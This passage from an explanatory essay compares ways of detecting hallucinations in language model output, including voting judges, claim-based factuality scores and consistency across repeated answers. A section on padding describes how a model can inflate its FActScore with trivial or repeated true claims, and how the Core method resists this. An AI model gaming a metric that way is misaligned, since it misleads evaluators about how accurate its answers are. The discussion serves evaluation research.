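ChainPoll came first on all four datasets and needed five extra model outputs per response, compared with 20 for SelfCheck-BertScore and G-Eval. Its average score was 0.781, but its performance varied widely across datasets. It correctly ranked about 85% of the pairs of hallucinated and clean responses on TriviaQA and about 70% on Open Assistant, which is arguably the closest of the four to ordinary chatbot use.

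Much of the advantage came from the detailed prompt. Without it, ChainPoll's average fell to that of SelfCheck-BertScore. The score fell most on DROP, from 0.794 to 0.537, which is close to guessing. To judge a DROP answer, the judge has to redo the calculation, and the detailed prompt apparently made it do so more carefully. The prompt made little difference on TriviaQA, where the judge mostly has to recall a fact.

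The simpler prompt still beat G-Eval by 0.094 on average, a little under half of ChainPoll's lead of 0.202. The yes-or-no verdicts, the position of the reasoning, or both may explain this smaller lead, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also cannot show how much polling contributed, because Friel and Sanyal do not report results for different numbers of votes. In later work on scoring individual retrieved passages, Galileo found that polling added very little and went back to a single answer.

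The comparison also favoured ChainPoll because Friel and Sanyal put considerable effort into their own prompt but only lightly adapted G-Eval's prompts to the new tasks. They do not mention developing the detailed prompt on separate examples, so some of its benefit may come from a good fit with these particular datasets.

### Who decided what was a hallucination

Friel and Sanyal began with human labels for the Open Assistant responses. They also prompted GPT-4 to label responses and found that it disagreed with the human annotators no more often than the annotators disagreed with one another, so they used GPT-4 as the only annotator for COVID-QA and TriviaQA. Galileo later extended this approach, using GPT-4's labels as the reference for new metrics.

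GPT-4 can disagree with people as often as they disagree with each other and still make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are hallucinated, and two people each mislabel six responses through carelessness, a different six each time, so they disagree on 12. GPT-4 mislabels another six, so it also disagrees with each person on 12. By Friel and Sanyal's criterion, it is as good as a human annotator. But if all six of its mistakes are false claims about obscure subjects that it accepted as true, its labels miss 30% of the hallucinations, all of one type. More human annotators could outvote the careless mistakes, but GPT-4 would probably repeat its mistakes if asked again.

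This affects the AUROC because gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 come from the same company and may well share factual errors. When both accept a false claim, the label is "clean", the judge's score is low, and the test counts the judge as right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that model judges make systematic errors, including some that depend on the judge's knowledge. Most evaluation systems still treat the judges' outputs as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

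Wrong labels can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in computer code, started with about 40,000 pairs of valid and supposedly hallucinated code completions. A model had written the hallucinated ones, and nobody had yet run them to check. A judge that accepted one of these was marked wrong even if the code worked. Measured accuracy therefore rises when the judge shares the annotator's mistakes and tends to fall when it doesn't. Without independent labels, we cannot tell which effect was larger in RealHall.

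ChainPoll's results are only weak evidence that mistakes shared by the judge model and GPT-4 inflated its score on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was highest on that dataset, where GPT-4 supplied all the labels, and lowest on Open Assistant, which had the human labels. But SelfCheck-BertScore, which doesn't use a judge model, improved even more, from 0.555 on Open Assistant to 0.784 on TriviaQA. Scores are probably higher on TriviaQA because trivia answers are short and make one claim each, which makes them easier to check.

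GPT-4's agreement with people was also measured on only one kind of task, chatbot requests from Open Assistant. That is weak evidence that GPT-4 can compare a medical answer with four scientific passages. Agreement on one task may not carry over to another field, such as law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and found that a model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. TriviaQA comes with correct answers, so Friel and Sanyal could have checked GPT-4's labels against them, but they do not report doing so.

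They did examine GPT-4's labels for NarrativeQA, a story question-answering dataset that they eventually rejected. GPT-4 marked 8% of ChatGPT's answers as hallucinated, but also 12% of the dataset's own reference answers. They then found that many of the questions could not be answered from the summaries supplied. The labels revealed this problem only because there were reference answers to compare.

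Friel and Sanyal labelled DROP responses using a word-overlap score, counting a response as hallucinated if it scored exactly zero and as clean otherwise. Under this rule, the answer "John Kasay" counts as clean when the right answer is "John Carney", because the first names match. If the right answer is "a tie", the correct reply "a draw" can count as hallucinated. A response that gives the right answer but adds an invented detail counts as clean, although it doesn't adhere to its context. Friel and Sanyal chose zero as the cut-off because it gave the best agreement with GPT-4, so GPT-4 indirectly influenced the DROP labels too.

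RealHall's results are now mainly of historical interest. Friel and Sanyal rejected SummEval because its summaries came from outdated models, and the same objection now applies to RealHall's gpt-3.5-turbo answers. Galileo removed that model from its testing area in November 2025 because it was deprecated, according to the company's *Release Notes*. Recent tests use much newer judges. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares gpt-6-sol with five "decision models", a recent and cheaper alternative, on 9,852 samples from six datasets. It finds the decision models practical for some types of hallucination but advises users to validate them first.

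### From a share of votes to a verdict

Galileo originally called its Correctness score Factuality. It defined the score as the fraction of "yes" votes and said that a low score indicated a high probability of hallucination. In December 2025, the documentation still described a continuous score from 0 to 1, with GPT-4o as the judge. By November 2026, Galileo described Correctness as a "boolean metric", which returns only true or false. The judge still votes several times, and the user still sees an explanation from the majority side, but no longer sees the share of votes.

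The same definition appears in Splunk's *Correctness* page from August 2026. Splunk belongs to Cisco, and Kovar (2026), in *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap*, lists Galileo among Cisco's recent acquisitions. The release notes from October 2025 to May 2026 do not mention the change, so its exact date is unclear. Context Adherence may have changed too. Its page still refers to values "close to 1", but Galileo's accuracy figures there treat every result as true or false.

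A verdict is easier to understand than a score of 0.6, and it fits the definition, under which a response either contains a false claim or does not. But it doesn't show how divided the votes were. If the majority decides, a response with five "factual" votes out of five and one with three out of five would both be marked true. A developer with limited time would want to check the divided case first, but can't identify it from the verdict.

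The loss also affects comparisons between systems. Suppose every response from one system gets three "factual" votes out of five, and every response from another gets five. The systems score 0.6 and 1 when the votes are averaged, but both score 100% when each response is given its majority verdict.

According to Galileo's overview, ChainPoll averages the votes instead of taking the majority because a majority verdict hides the judge's uncertainty. If two of three votes are "yes", the score of 0.667 shows that the judge leans towards "yes" but is not certain, and rounding it up to "yes" removes that information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* provides independent evidence that this information is useful. In its tests, averaging over a judge's possible verdicts was more accurate than taking the single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. Those averages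 used the model's probabilities, not repeated votes, but both methods preserve information about the judge's uncertainty.

A verdict also fixes the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Splunk reports that GPT-4.1, tested as the judge on 847 responses labelled by human experts, marked 72% of the false responses as false and 94% of the true ones as true. With the old score, a developer could have caught more false responses by flagging everything below 0.8 and accepting more false alarms. Now the developer has to try another judge model or edit a copy of the prompt, something Galileo has allowed since October 2025.

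## Splitting a response into claims and checking each one

Each ChainPoll vote is a verdict on the whole response, so a biography with one wrong date can get the same score as one that is wrong throughout. Claim-based metrics split the response into single checkable statements, check each one, and report the share that pass. A developer can also see which statements failed.

### From a response to a score

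Most of these metrics follow the same five steps. An example response is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics."

1. Split the response into claims. Here there are four: the birthplace, the birth year, the two prizes, and the field of both prizes.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "She won two Nobel Prizes" becomes "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes".
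3. Find evidence. For context adherence this is the supplied context, and for factual correctness it usually comes from a search.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

Curie's second prize was in chemistry, so three of the four claims pass and the score is 0.75.

RAGAS, the tool that Mohammadi tried in the pilot on partly covered questions, computes its faithfulness score with two prompts, as Es, James and colleagues explain in *Ragas* (2023). The first contains the question and the answer, and tells a judge model to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer". The second contains the context and the list of statements. The judge must briefly explain, for each statement, whether the context supports it, and then answer yes or no. If S is the set of statements and V is the set of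 those that the judge accepted, the score is

F = |V| / |S|

A RAGAS score of 0.8 therefore means something different from a Context Adherence score of 0.8 under the original ChainPoll method. The RAGAS score means the judge found support for four claims in five, while the ChainPoll score means the judge voted four times in five that the entire response was supported. A response with five claims, one of them clearly unsupported, should score 0.8 under RAGAS and 0 under ChainPoll.

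Es and colleagues tested the score on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the judge's training data ended. ChatGPT answered one question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer, agreeing in about 95% of cases and settling the rest by discussion. RAGAS agreed with the annotators' choice 95% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with it 72% of the time when grading each answer from 0 to 10, with ties broken at random, and 54% of the time when choosing between the two directly.

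This was an easy test because one of the two answers came from a model that had not seen the page and could hardly have known about the event. It shows that RAGAS can distinguish a grounded answer from a guess, but not that a score of 0.8 means 80% of a response's claims are supported.

Newer tests give more reason for caution about individual scores. *ragR* (2026), a version of RAGAS for the programming language R, compares its scores with the judgements of two annotators on three document collections. The scores and the annotators generally agreed, but they differed more on identifying unsupported statements, which is the main purpose of the score. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) used a recent version of RAGAS with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the faithfulness scores but not the ranking of the RAG systems.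 On 220 examples, scores from a third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, correlated only moderately with those from GPT-5.1 (0.44). The paper therefore bases its main conclusions on rankings.

RAGAS also has a "factual correctness" metric, which is narrower than its name suggests. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it splits both the response and a reference answer into claims and compares the two lists, so it isn't reference-free. A true claim counts against the response if the reference answer omits it.

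The two RAGAS scores can differ widely. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions about telecommunications documents. Qwen3.5 9B had the highest faithfulness score, 0.859, but scored only 0.303 for factual correctness. The search step ranked the correct passage in the top three for only 28.5% of the questions, so the model may often have answered faithfully from the wrong passage, like the model that took the number of EU member states from an outdated page.

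### How a checker decides

RAGAS uses a large judge model to decide whether each claim is supported. A small entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, can do this with less compute. It takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentence "The museum opened in 1987" entails "The museum opened in the 1980s" and contradicts "The museum opened in 1990". It neither entails nor contradicts "Entry is free". For context adherence, only entailment counts as support.

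Traditional NLI models are designed for short segments, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Core* (2024), so they have trouble with long passages. SummaC, a 2022 method for checking summaries, avoids this by splitting the document and the summary into sentences and computing an entailment score for every document-summary sentence pair. Its simpler version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them to score the summary. Suppose a document has three sentences and its summary has two. If the first summary sentence scores 0.05, 0.92 and 0.10 against the document's sentences, and the second scores 0.20, 0.15 and 0.08, the summary's score is the average of 0.92 and 0.20, which is 0.56.

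This approach can fail when a claim needs evidence from two sentences. In the earlier George Harrison example, the claim about his age needs both his date of birth and the album's release date. If the dates are in separate sentences, neither sentence entails the claim on its own, so a checker that keeps only the highest score will probably reject it.

*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small checker trained to combine evidence from several sentences. To create its training examples, the researchers had GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote a document that supported the claim by including the information from all the sentences, and a second version that left out one sentence, so that one fact, and therefore the whole claim, should no longer be supported. The researchers kept the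 second version only if another GPT-4 check confirmed this. Because the two documents are so similar, the small model has to learn to check every fact in the claim.

Another method created synthetic examples by deleting sentences from real documents. The researchers trained their best model, with 770 million parameters, on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset. Across ten datasets with human labels, it was about as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. Cost matters because the number of checks grows quickly. A biography of 110 to 150 words may contain 26 to 41 claims, and comparing each with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks.

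The researchers also found that MiniCheck could check whole sentences just as well without splitting them. In contrast, *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting claims first improved an 8-billion-parameter NLI model's accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 percentage points where the claims were already simple and by 25.8 points on complex scientific claims. The results are compatible if splitting mainly helps checkers that have not learned to examine several facts at once. The gain is hard to interpret, though, because *CREDENCE* describes two different rules for combining the verdicts on the parts: a majority vote in one place and rejection after a single refuted part in another.

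Even when splitting doesn't improve accuracy, it shows which part of a sentence is wrong and allows partial credit.

### Checking claims against the world

A program that estimates factual correctness has to find its own evidence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) does this for biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. It splits each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. A model's FActScore is the average of these shares over its responses, excluding abstentions.

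The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit these assumptions fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three.

Min and colleagues first used human annotators. Some corrected the lists of claims that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had extracted from biographies of 183 people, and others checked the claims against Wikipedia. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which model wrote the biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search-based Perplexity 71.5%. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, and counting these as zero would reduce its score to 50.0%.

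The researchers then compared several automatic methods with these human scores:

| Who checked the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT, no evidence | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT, with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA, with passages and a second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

When ChatGPT judged claims without evidence, it accepted far too many, overestimating the scores of InstructGPT and of ChatGPT itself by more than 30 percentage points. Galileo's Correctness judge also works without evidence. Its error may be much smaller, because it uses newer models and reasons before it answers, whereas ChatGPT was asked only "True or False?" Still, the result shows why a search step is useful.

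Min and colleagues give an error rate below 2% for the automatic score, measured as the gap between the human and automatic averages using the best method for each model. The method in the last row was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for Perplexity, where a different method did best. Mistakes on single claims can also cancel out, so a checker that accepts ten unsupported claims and rejects ten supported ones leaves the average unchanged. As a checker, ChatGPT judged individual claims better than LLaMA did, but most of its mistakes were in the same direction, so its averages were often worse.

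A claim can be true even if Wikipedia doesn't support it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that seven conflicted with a page only when it was read as a whole, often because the page left out something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. One such claim was that an actor had donated to charities. Annotators had mislabeled three others.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search to cover more subjects. Its original version used GPT-3.5, according to *HalluLens* (2025). SAFE splits the response with FActScore's prompt, rewrites vague references, removes claims it considers irrelevant, and searches for evidence on the rest. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out that SAFE's developers had evaluated it only on FActScore's biographies. They also found that its relevance check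 removed some claims worth checking, and that its splitting step extracted statements no search could settle, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV."

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. The extraction model is given one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, but only 0.03 in its short stories. To check each claim, VeriScore enters it into Google and gives a judge model the titles and short extracts of up to ten results.

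Song and colleagues used human raters to test the two main steps. For the first, three raters compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and chose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements (93%). The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, although the check might have removed some of the poor claims.

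Annotators checked 320 claims against search results. All three annotators checked 50 of these claims and agreed completely on 82% of them. Across all 320 claims, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most of its "unsupported" verdicts mean that the search results were inconclusive. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people had seen stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The researchers searched at length and found no evidence either way.

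Song and colleagues tried several models as judges and found that GPT-4o agreed best with the annotators. They then trained small open models to extract the claims and check them, because scoring 400 responses with the large models cost $1,038. Their checker, based on Llama 3 8B, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.841 against the human labels.

VeriScore remains in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) keeps VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim but is designed to calculate scores faster, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

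### The score depends on the splitting

The same response can get different scores depending on how it is split into claims. Suppose the splitter finds five claims and the evidence supports four of them, for a score of 0.80. If the splitter divides one of the supported claims into three, and the evidence supports all three, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86. If it instead divides only the unsupported claim into three unsupported ones, the score falls to 4/7, or 0.57.

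Real splitters differ by at least this much. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the evidence supports only the first two, the score is 0.5, but it would be 0 with a splitter that kept only the last and most complete claim.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied different splitting methods to the same biographies written by 12 models. The coarsest method produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography and the finest 42.3, counting only claims that the original sentence actually made. The FActScores also changed with the method. The finest method, which the researchers had developed themselves, gave lower scores than most of the others.

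These effects can be small when averaged over many responses. Jiang and colleagues found that biographies by Mistral scored 54.0% with FActScore's usual splitting method and 53.9% with the finest-grained one from Wanner and colleagues. Extra splits of supported and unsupported claims may roughly cancel out across a large set, but a developer who sets a minimum score for each response can't rely on this.

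A splitter may also omit a claim or add one that the response never made, and the metric then counts the mistake against the model that wrote the response. In tests by Wanner and colleagues, one method based on grammatical analysis turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", and only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences. The researchers recommend discarding any claim that isn't supported by the sentence it came from.

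Recent splitters seem to make few mistakes of this kind. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses. Only one claim misrepresented its response, and another 13 were accurate but hard to understand on their own.

It is less clear how finely to split a response. Small claims make an error easier to locate but can lose the words that made the original true. In Mohammadi's pilot, some answers changed "most programmes require 6.5" to a flat requirement, and a careless splitter could make the same mistake. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between keeping a claim small and keeping it clear without its context. It finds that splitting a claim into as many facts as it contains avoids some of the vague fragments produced by a fixed form with six slots.

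*TriQua* (2026) stores each claim as a basic statement with its qualifiers attached, so that a date or condition can stay with the statement it limits. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), experts rated the output of four splitters without knowing which splitter had produced it. They judged whether the claims were verifiable, clear, true to the original, complete and free of repetition. The last two criteria can conflict, since a more complete list often repeats more.

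### Padding with trivial claims

A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding statements that are almost certainly true. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that Biden is a human and gets a perfect score. Developers sometimes train models to score well on these metrics, so this kind of padding could appear without anyone intending it.

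To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write either uninformative or repetitive biographies. They scored the biographies using FActScore with and without Core, their remedy.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
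| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies beat Mistral's ordinary ones by 28 points. Core reverses the order.

Core runs between the splitting and checking steps and selects which claims to count. It first removes overlap, so if one claim entails another, Core can keep only one of them. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so a response can't earn credit for both.

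Second, Core weights each claim by how informative it is. The user or a language model writes a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in the subject area, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". An NLI model estimates the probability p of the claim given each statement, and the weight is −log p, using the highest p. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. Core selects the set of non-overlapping claims with the greatest total weight and requires a minimum share of them to follow from the original sentences. It excludes claims that the listed statements entail.

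In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, made about half of them false, and added padding. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals under FActScore, but never under Core. The tests show that Core resists these two tricks, but the researchers did not compare its scores with human labels, so we can't conclude from the tests that its scores are more accurate in general. Core also depends on its NLI models and on the list of obvious statements, and padding that the list doesn't anticipate could still raise the score.

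### Precision, length and F1@K

The share of supported claims is a form of precision, so it doesn't penalise omissions. A response whose only claim is supported scores 1, and a detailed response with 60 supported claims out of 70 scores 0.86. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting a model's abstention rate and average number of claims next to its FActScore.

SAFE's developers instead combined precision with a measure of length, in a score called F1@K that VeriScore also uses. Let C be the number of claims in a response, S the number of supported ones, and K the number of supported claims that a complete response should contain. Precision is P = S/C. Recall is R = S/K, but never more than 1. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if there are no supported claims. For K = 64, the two responses compare as follows:

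| Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 60 of 70 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The longer response now scores much higher, despite its ten unsupported claims. As long as S is no more than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(C + K). Adding a claim raises C by 1, and also raises S by 1 if the claim has support. The expected score therefore rises whenever the chance of support is greater than S/(C + K), which is half the current score. The short response has a score of 0.27, so adding a guess with only a 14% chance of being right would raise its score on average. Once a response has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps on average only if its chance of support is greater than the share of existing claims that have support.

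Trivial claims count towards K too, so F1@K doesn't prevent padding. Below K it can reward padding twice, through both precision and recall.

The choice of K therefore determines how much detail the metric rewards. According to *HalluLens*, SAFE bases recall on the length people prefer, with results reported for K = 64 and K = 178. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at both settings, with 95.0% at K = 64 and 66.4% at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5%. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 and adds a line to each prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible. This makes the metric fairer, because the request for a long answer is at least explicit.

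Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of task, using the median number of claims in responses from all the models they tested. K was 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations and 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers. A response with 11 supported claims and no others would score 1 on the chatbot task and 0.51 on LongFact. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead.

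Setting K to the median avoids an arbitrary number, but it makes each model's score depend on the other models in the test. Adding several models that write long responses can raise K and lower the scores of concise models, even though their responses haven't changed. Song and colleagues recognise that F1@K favours long outputs and that users may not prefer them. The newer of two GPT-3.5 versions wrote about nine sentences per response and had an average VeriScore of 43.5, while the older one wrote about sixteen and averaged 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the newer version's low score to its shorter responses.

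I think evaluators should choose K based on what the application needs, before they see the results. Someone who asks for a train time needs one claim, while a researcher who asks for a literature review may need a hundred.

### What an average hides

If a response about a medicine contains 20 claims and 19 are supported, its score is 0.95 whether the other claim gives the wrong year of approval or ten times the safe dose. FActScore assumes all claims are equally important, which is reasonable for comparing models on biographies but dangerous for deciding whether to show a patient a particular response. Core's weights don't solve this, because they measure how surprising a claim is, and a dangerous claim can sound ordinary. A developer could add weights for harm, but would first have to decide how many wrong dates are as bad as one wrong dose. A simpler rule is to reject any response with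 an unsupported claim about dosage, whatever its score. The score also doesn't show the number of errors, since 0.95 means one error in a response with 20 claims but five in a response with 100.

Claims that are each true can still be misleading together. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence in which a 1968 championship win solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A splitter could extract the win and the reputation as separate claims, and a search could support both, but neither claim would include the causal link implied by "solidified". Similarly, a biography could mix the careers of two people with the same name, and a search might find a page about one of them to support each claim.

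Omissions can also mislead. Min and colleagues give an example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision. It describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it, so a reader can't tell how she became queen.

*The Warrant Gap* tests a partial remedy, in which the checker sees the whole original claim when it judges each part. This could help with links inside a sentence, such as the one about Norris. Finding a contradiction or a mixed-up identity across several paragraphs requires a checker that reads the whole response, as ChainPoll's judge does.

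## Disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of error

ChainPoll and the claim-based metrics rely on an assessor that reads the finished response. Another approach is to ask the model that wrote the response the same question several more times and check whether the answers agree.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. A model that has to continue "Lionel Messi is a" will give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi probably appears many times in its training text. For "John Smith is a", no continuation is much more probable than the rest. The model still has to produce a word, which is likely to be wrong and to differ on the next attempt.

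Split votes in ChainPoll show the judge model's uncertainty about a fixed response. If we instead rerun the model that wrote the response on the same prompt, disagreement among its answers shows that model's own uncertainty about the answer. This method requires no evidence or knowledgeable judge, but it needs the original model and prompt, so we can't use it to check text of unknown origin.

### SelfCheckGPT

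Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write a passage using its most probable wording, then 20 more from the same prompt with more randomness. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 others and gives the sentence a score, usually between 0 (consistent) and 1 (inconsistent).

The researchers tried five ways of making the comparison, and two worked best. The "Prompt" variant asks a language model whether each new passage supports the sentence, counts "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0, and averages the results. If 15 of the 20 passages don't support a sentence, its score is 0.75. The other uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that each passage contradicts the sentence, then averages those probabilities. Both compare one text with another, so neither requires knowing which is true.

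The test set consisted of 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, with human labels for all 1,908 sentences. The Prompt variant had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.934 and the NLI variant 0.925. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 73% of the sentences contained an error and random guessing would score 0.730. On the harder task of finding completely invented sentences in passages that weren't invented throughout, the Prompt variant scored 0.532 and random guessing 0.297.

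The variant based on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two sentences are, did worse than GPT-3's own word probabilities at finding false sentences. It was still the strongest method that ChainPoll was compared against, because Friel and Sanyal left out the NLI and Prompt variants.

When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 passages with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article, the Prompt variant's correlation with human scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Repeated answers are therefore a fairly good substitute for evidence, but real evidence is better when available.

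### Grouping answers by meaning

A model can give the same answer in many different wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, and a method that measures variation in wording would treat them as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping the answers before measuring how much they vary:

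1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A language model or an NLI model makes this decision.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group and add up the terms in

SE = −Σ p ln p

The standard version calculates p from the probabilities the model gave to its answers. A "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group instead, so it works without access to those probabilities, and it performs about as well.

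Suppose we ask a model ten times who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (Jon Fosse), and its answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The semantic entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The table compares this with some other outcomes.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 Fosse | 0 |
| 10 Murakami | 0 |
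| 7 Fosse, 2 Murakami, 1 Rushdie | 0.80 |
| 7 Murakami, 2 Fosse, 1 Rushdie | 0.80 |
| 10 different names | 2.30 |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so it scores the question rather than any particular answer. In the third row, "Fosse" and "Rushdie" get the same score. SelfCheckGPT would score them differently, because most of the other answers support "Fosse" and none supports "Rushdie".

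The grouping step can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly reported a likely error.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model is asked the same question repeatedly about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

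"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" reports tests of six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google queries and arithmetic word problems. The models answered without supporting passages, because they made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.687.

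The labels counted every wrong answer as an error, including those that a model gives consistently. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a principal type of error, because the trained classifier did worse even though it could in theory detect other types too. This is some evidence for their view, but the classifier was simple and may also have done worse because it was a weak detector.

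Longer texts require an extra step. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may discuss the subject's family and the other their career, and this difference doesn't indicate whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. They then averaged the semantic entropy over each claim's questions. This average detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claims were likely to be true.

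### Confident errors and open questions

Disagreement between repeated answers measures how uncertain the model is, but a model can be certain of a wrong answer. If its training data repeats a misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

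A model can be confidently wrong even on a question it is able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined hallucinations on such questions and found that between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the threshold for high certainty. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models, prompts and measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. These shares exclude hallucinations on questions the model couldn't answer. Both papers also found many correct answers with low certainty, which a detector that relies on certainty would flag by mistake.

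Some questions produce disagreement because they have several correct answers. If we ask a model ten times to name any winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature, it could give ten different names, all correct. The semantic entropy would be 2.30, the highest possible with ten answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty scores rose for such questions under every method it tested, so correct and incorrect answers became harder to tell apart.

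Ambiguous questions can have the opposite effect. "Who won the Nobel Prize in 2023?" doesn't specify which prize, but a model may name the literature winner in all ten answers. In the same paper, ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty scores than questions the models answered incorrectly, because the models tended to use one interpretation.

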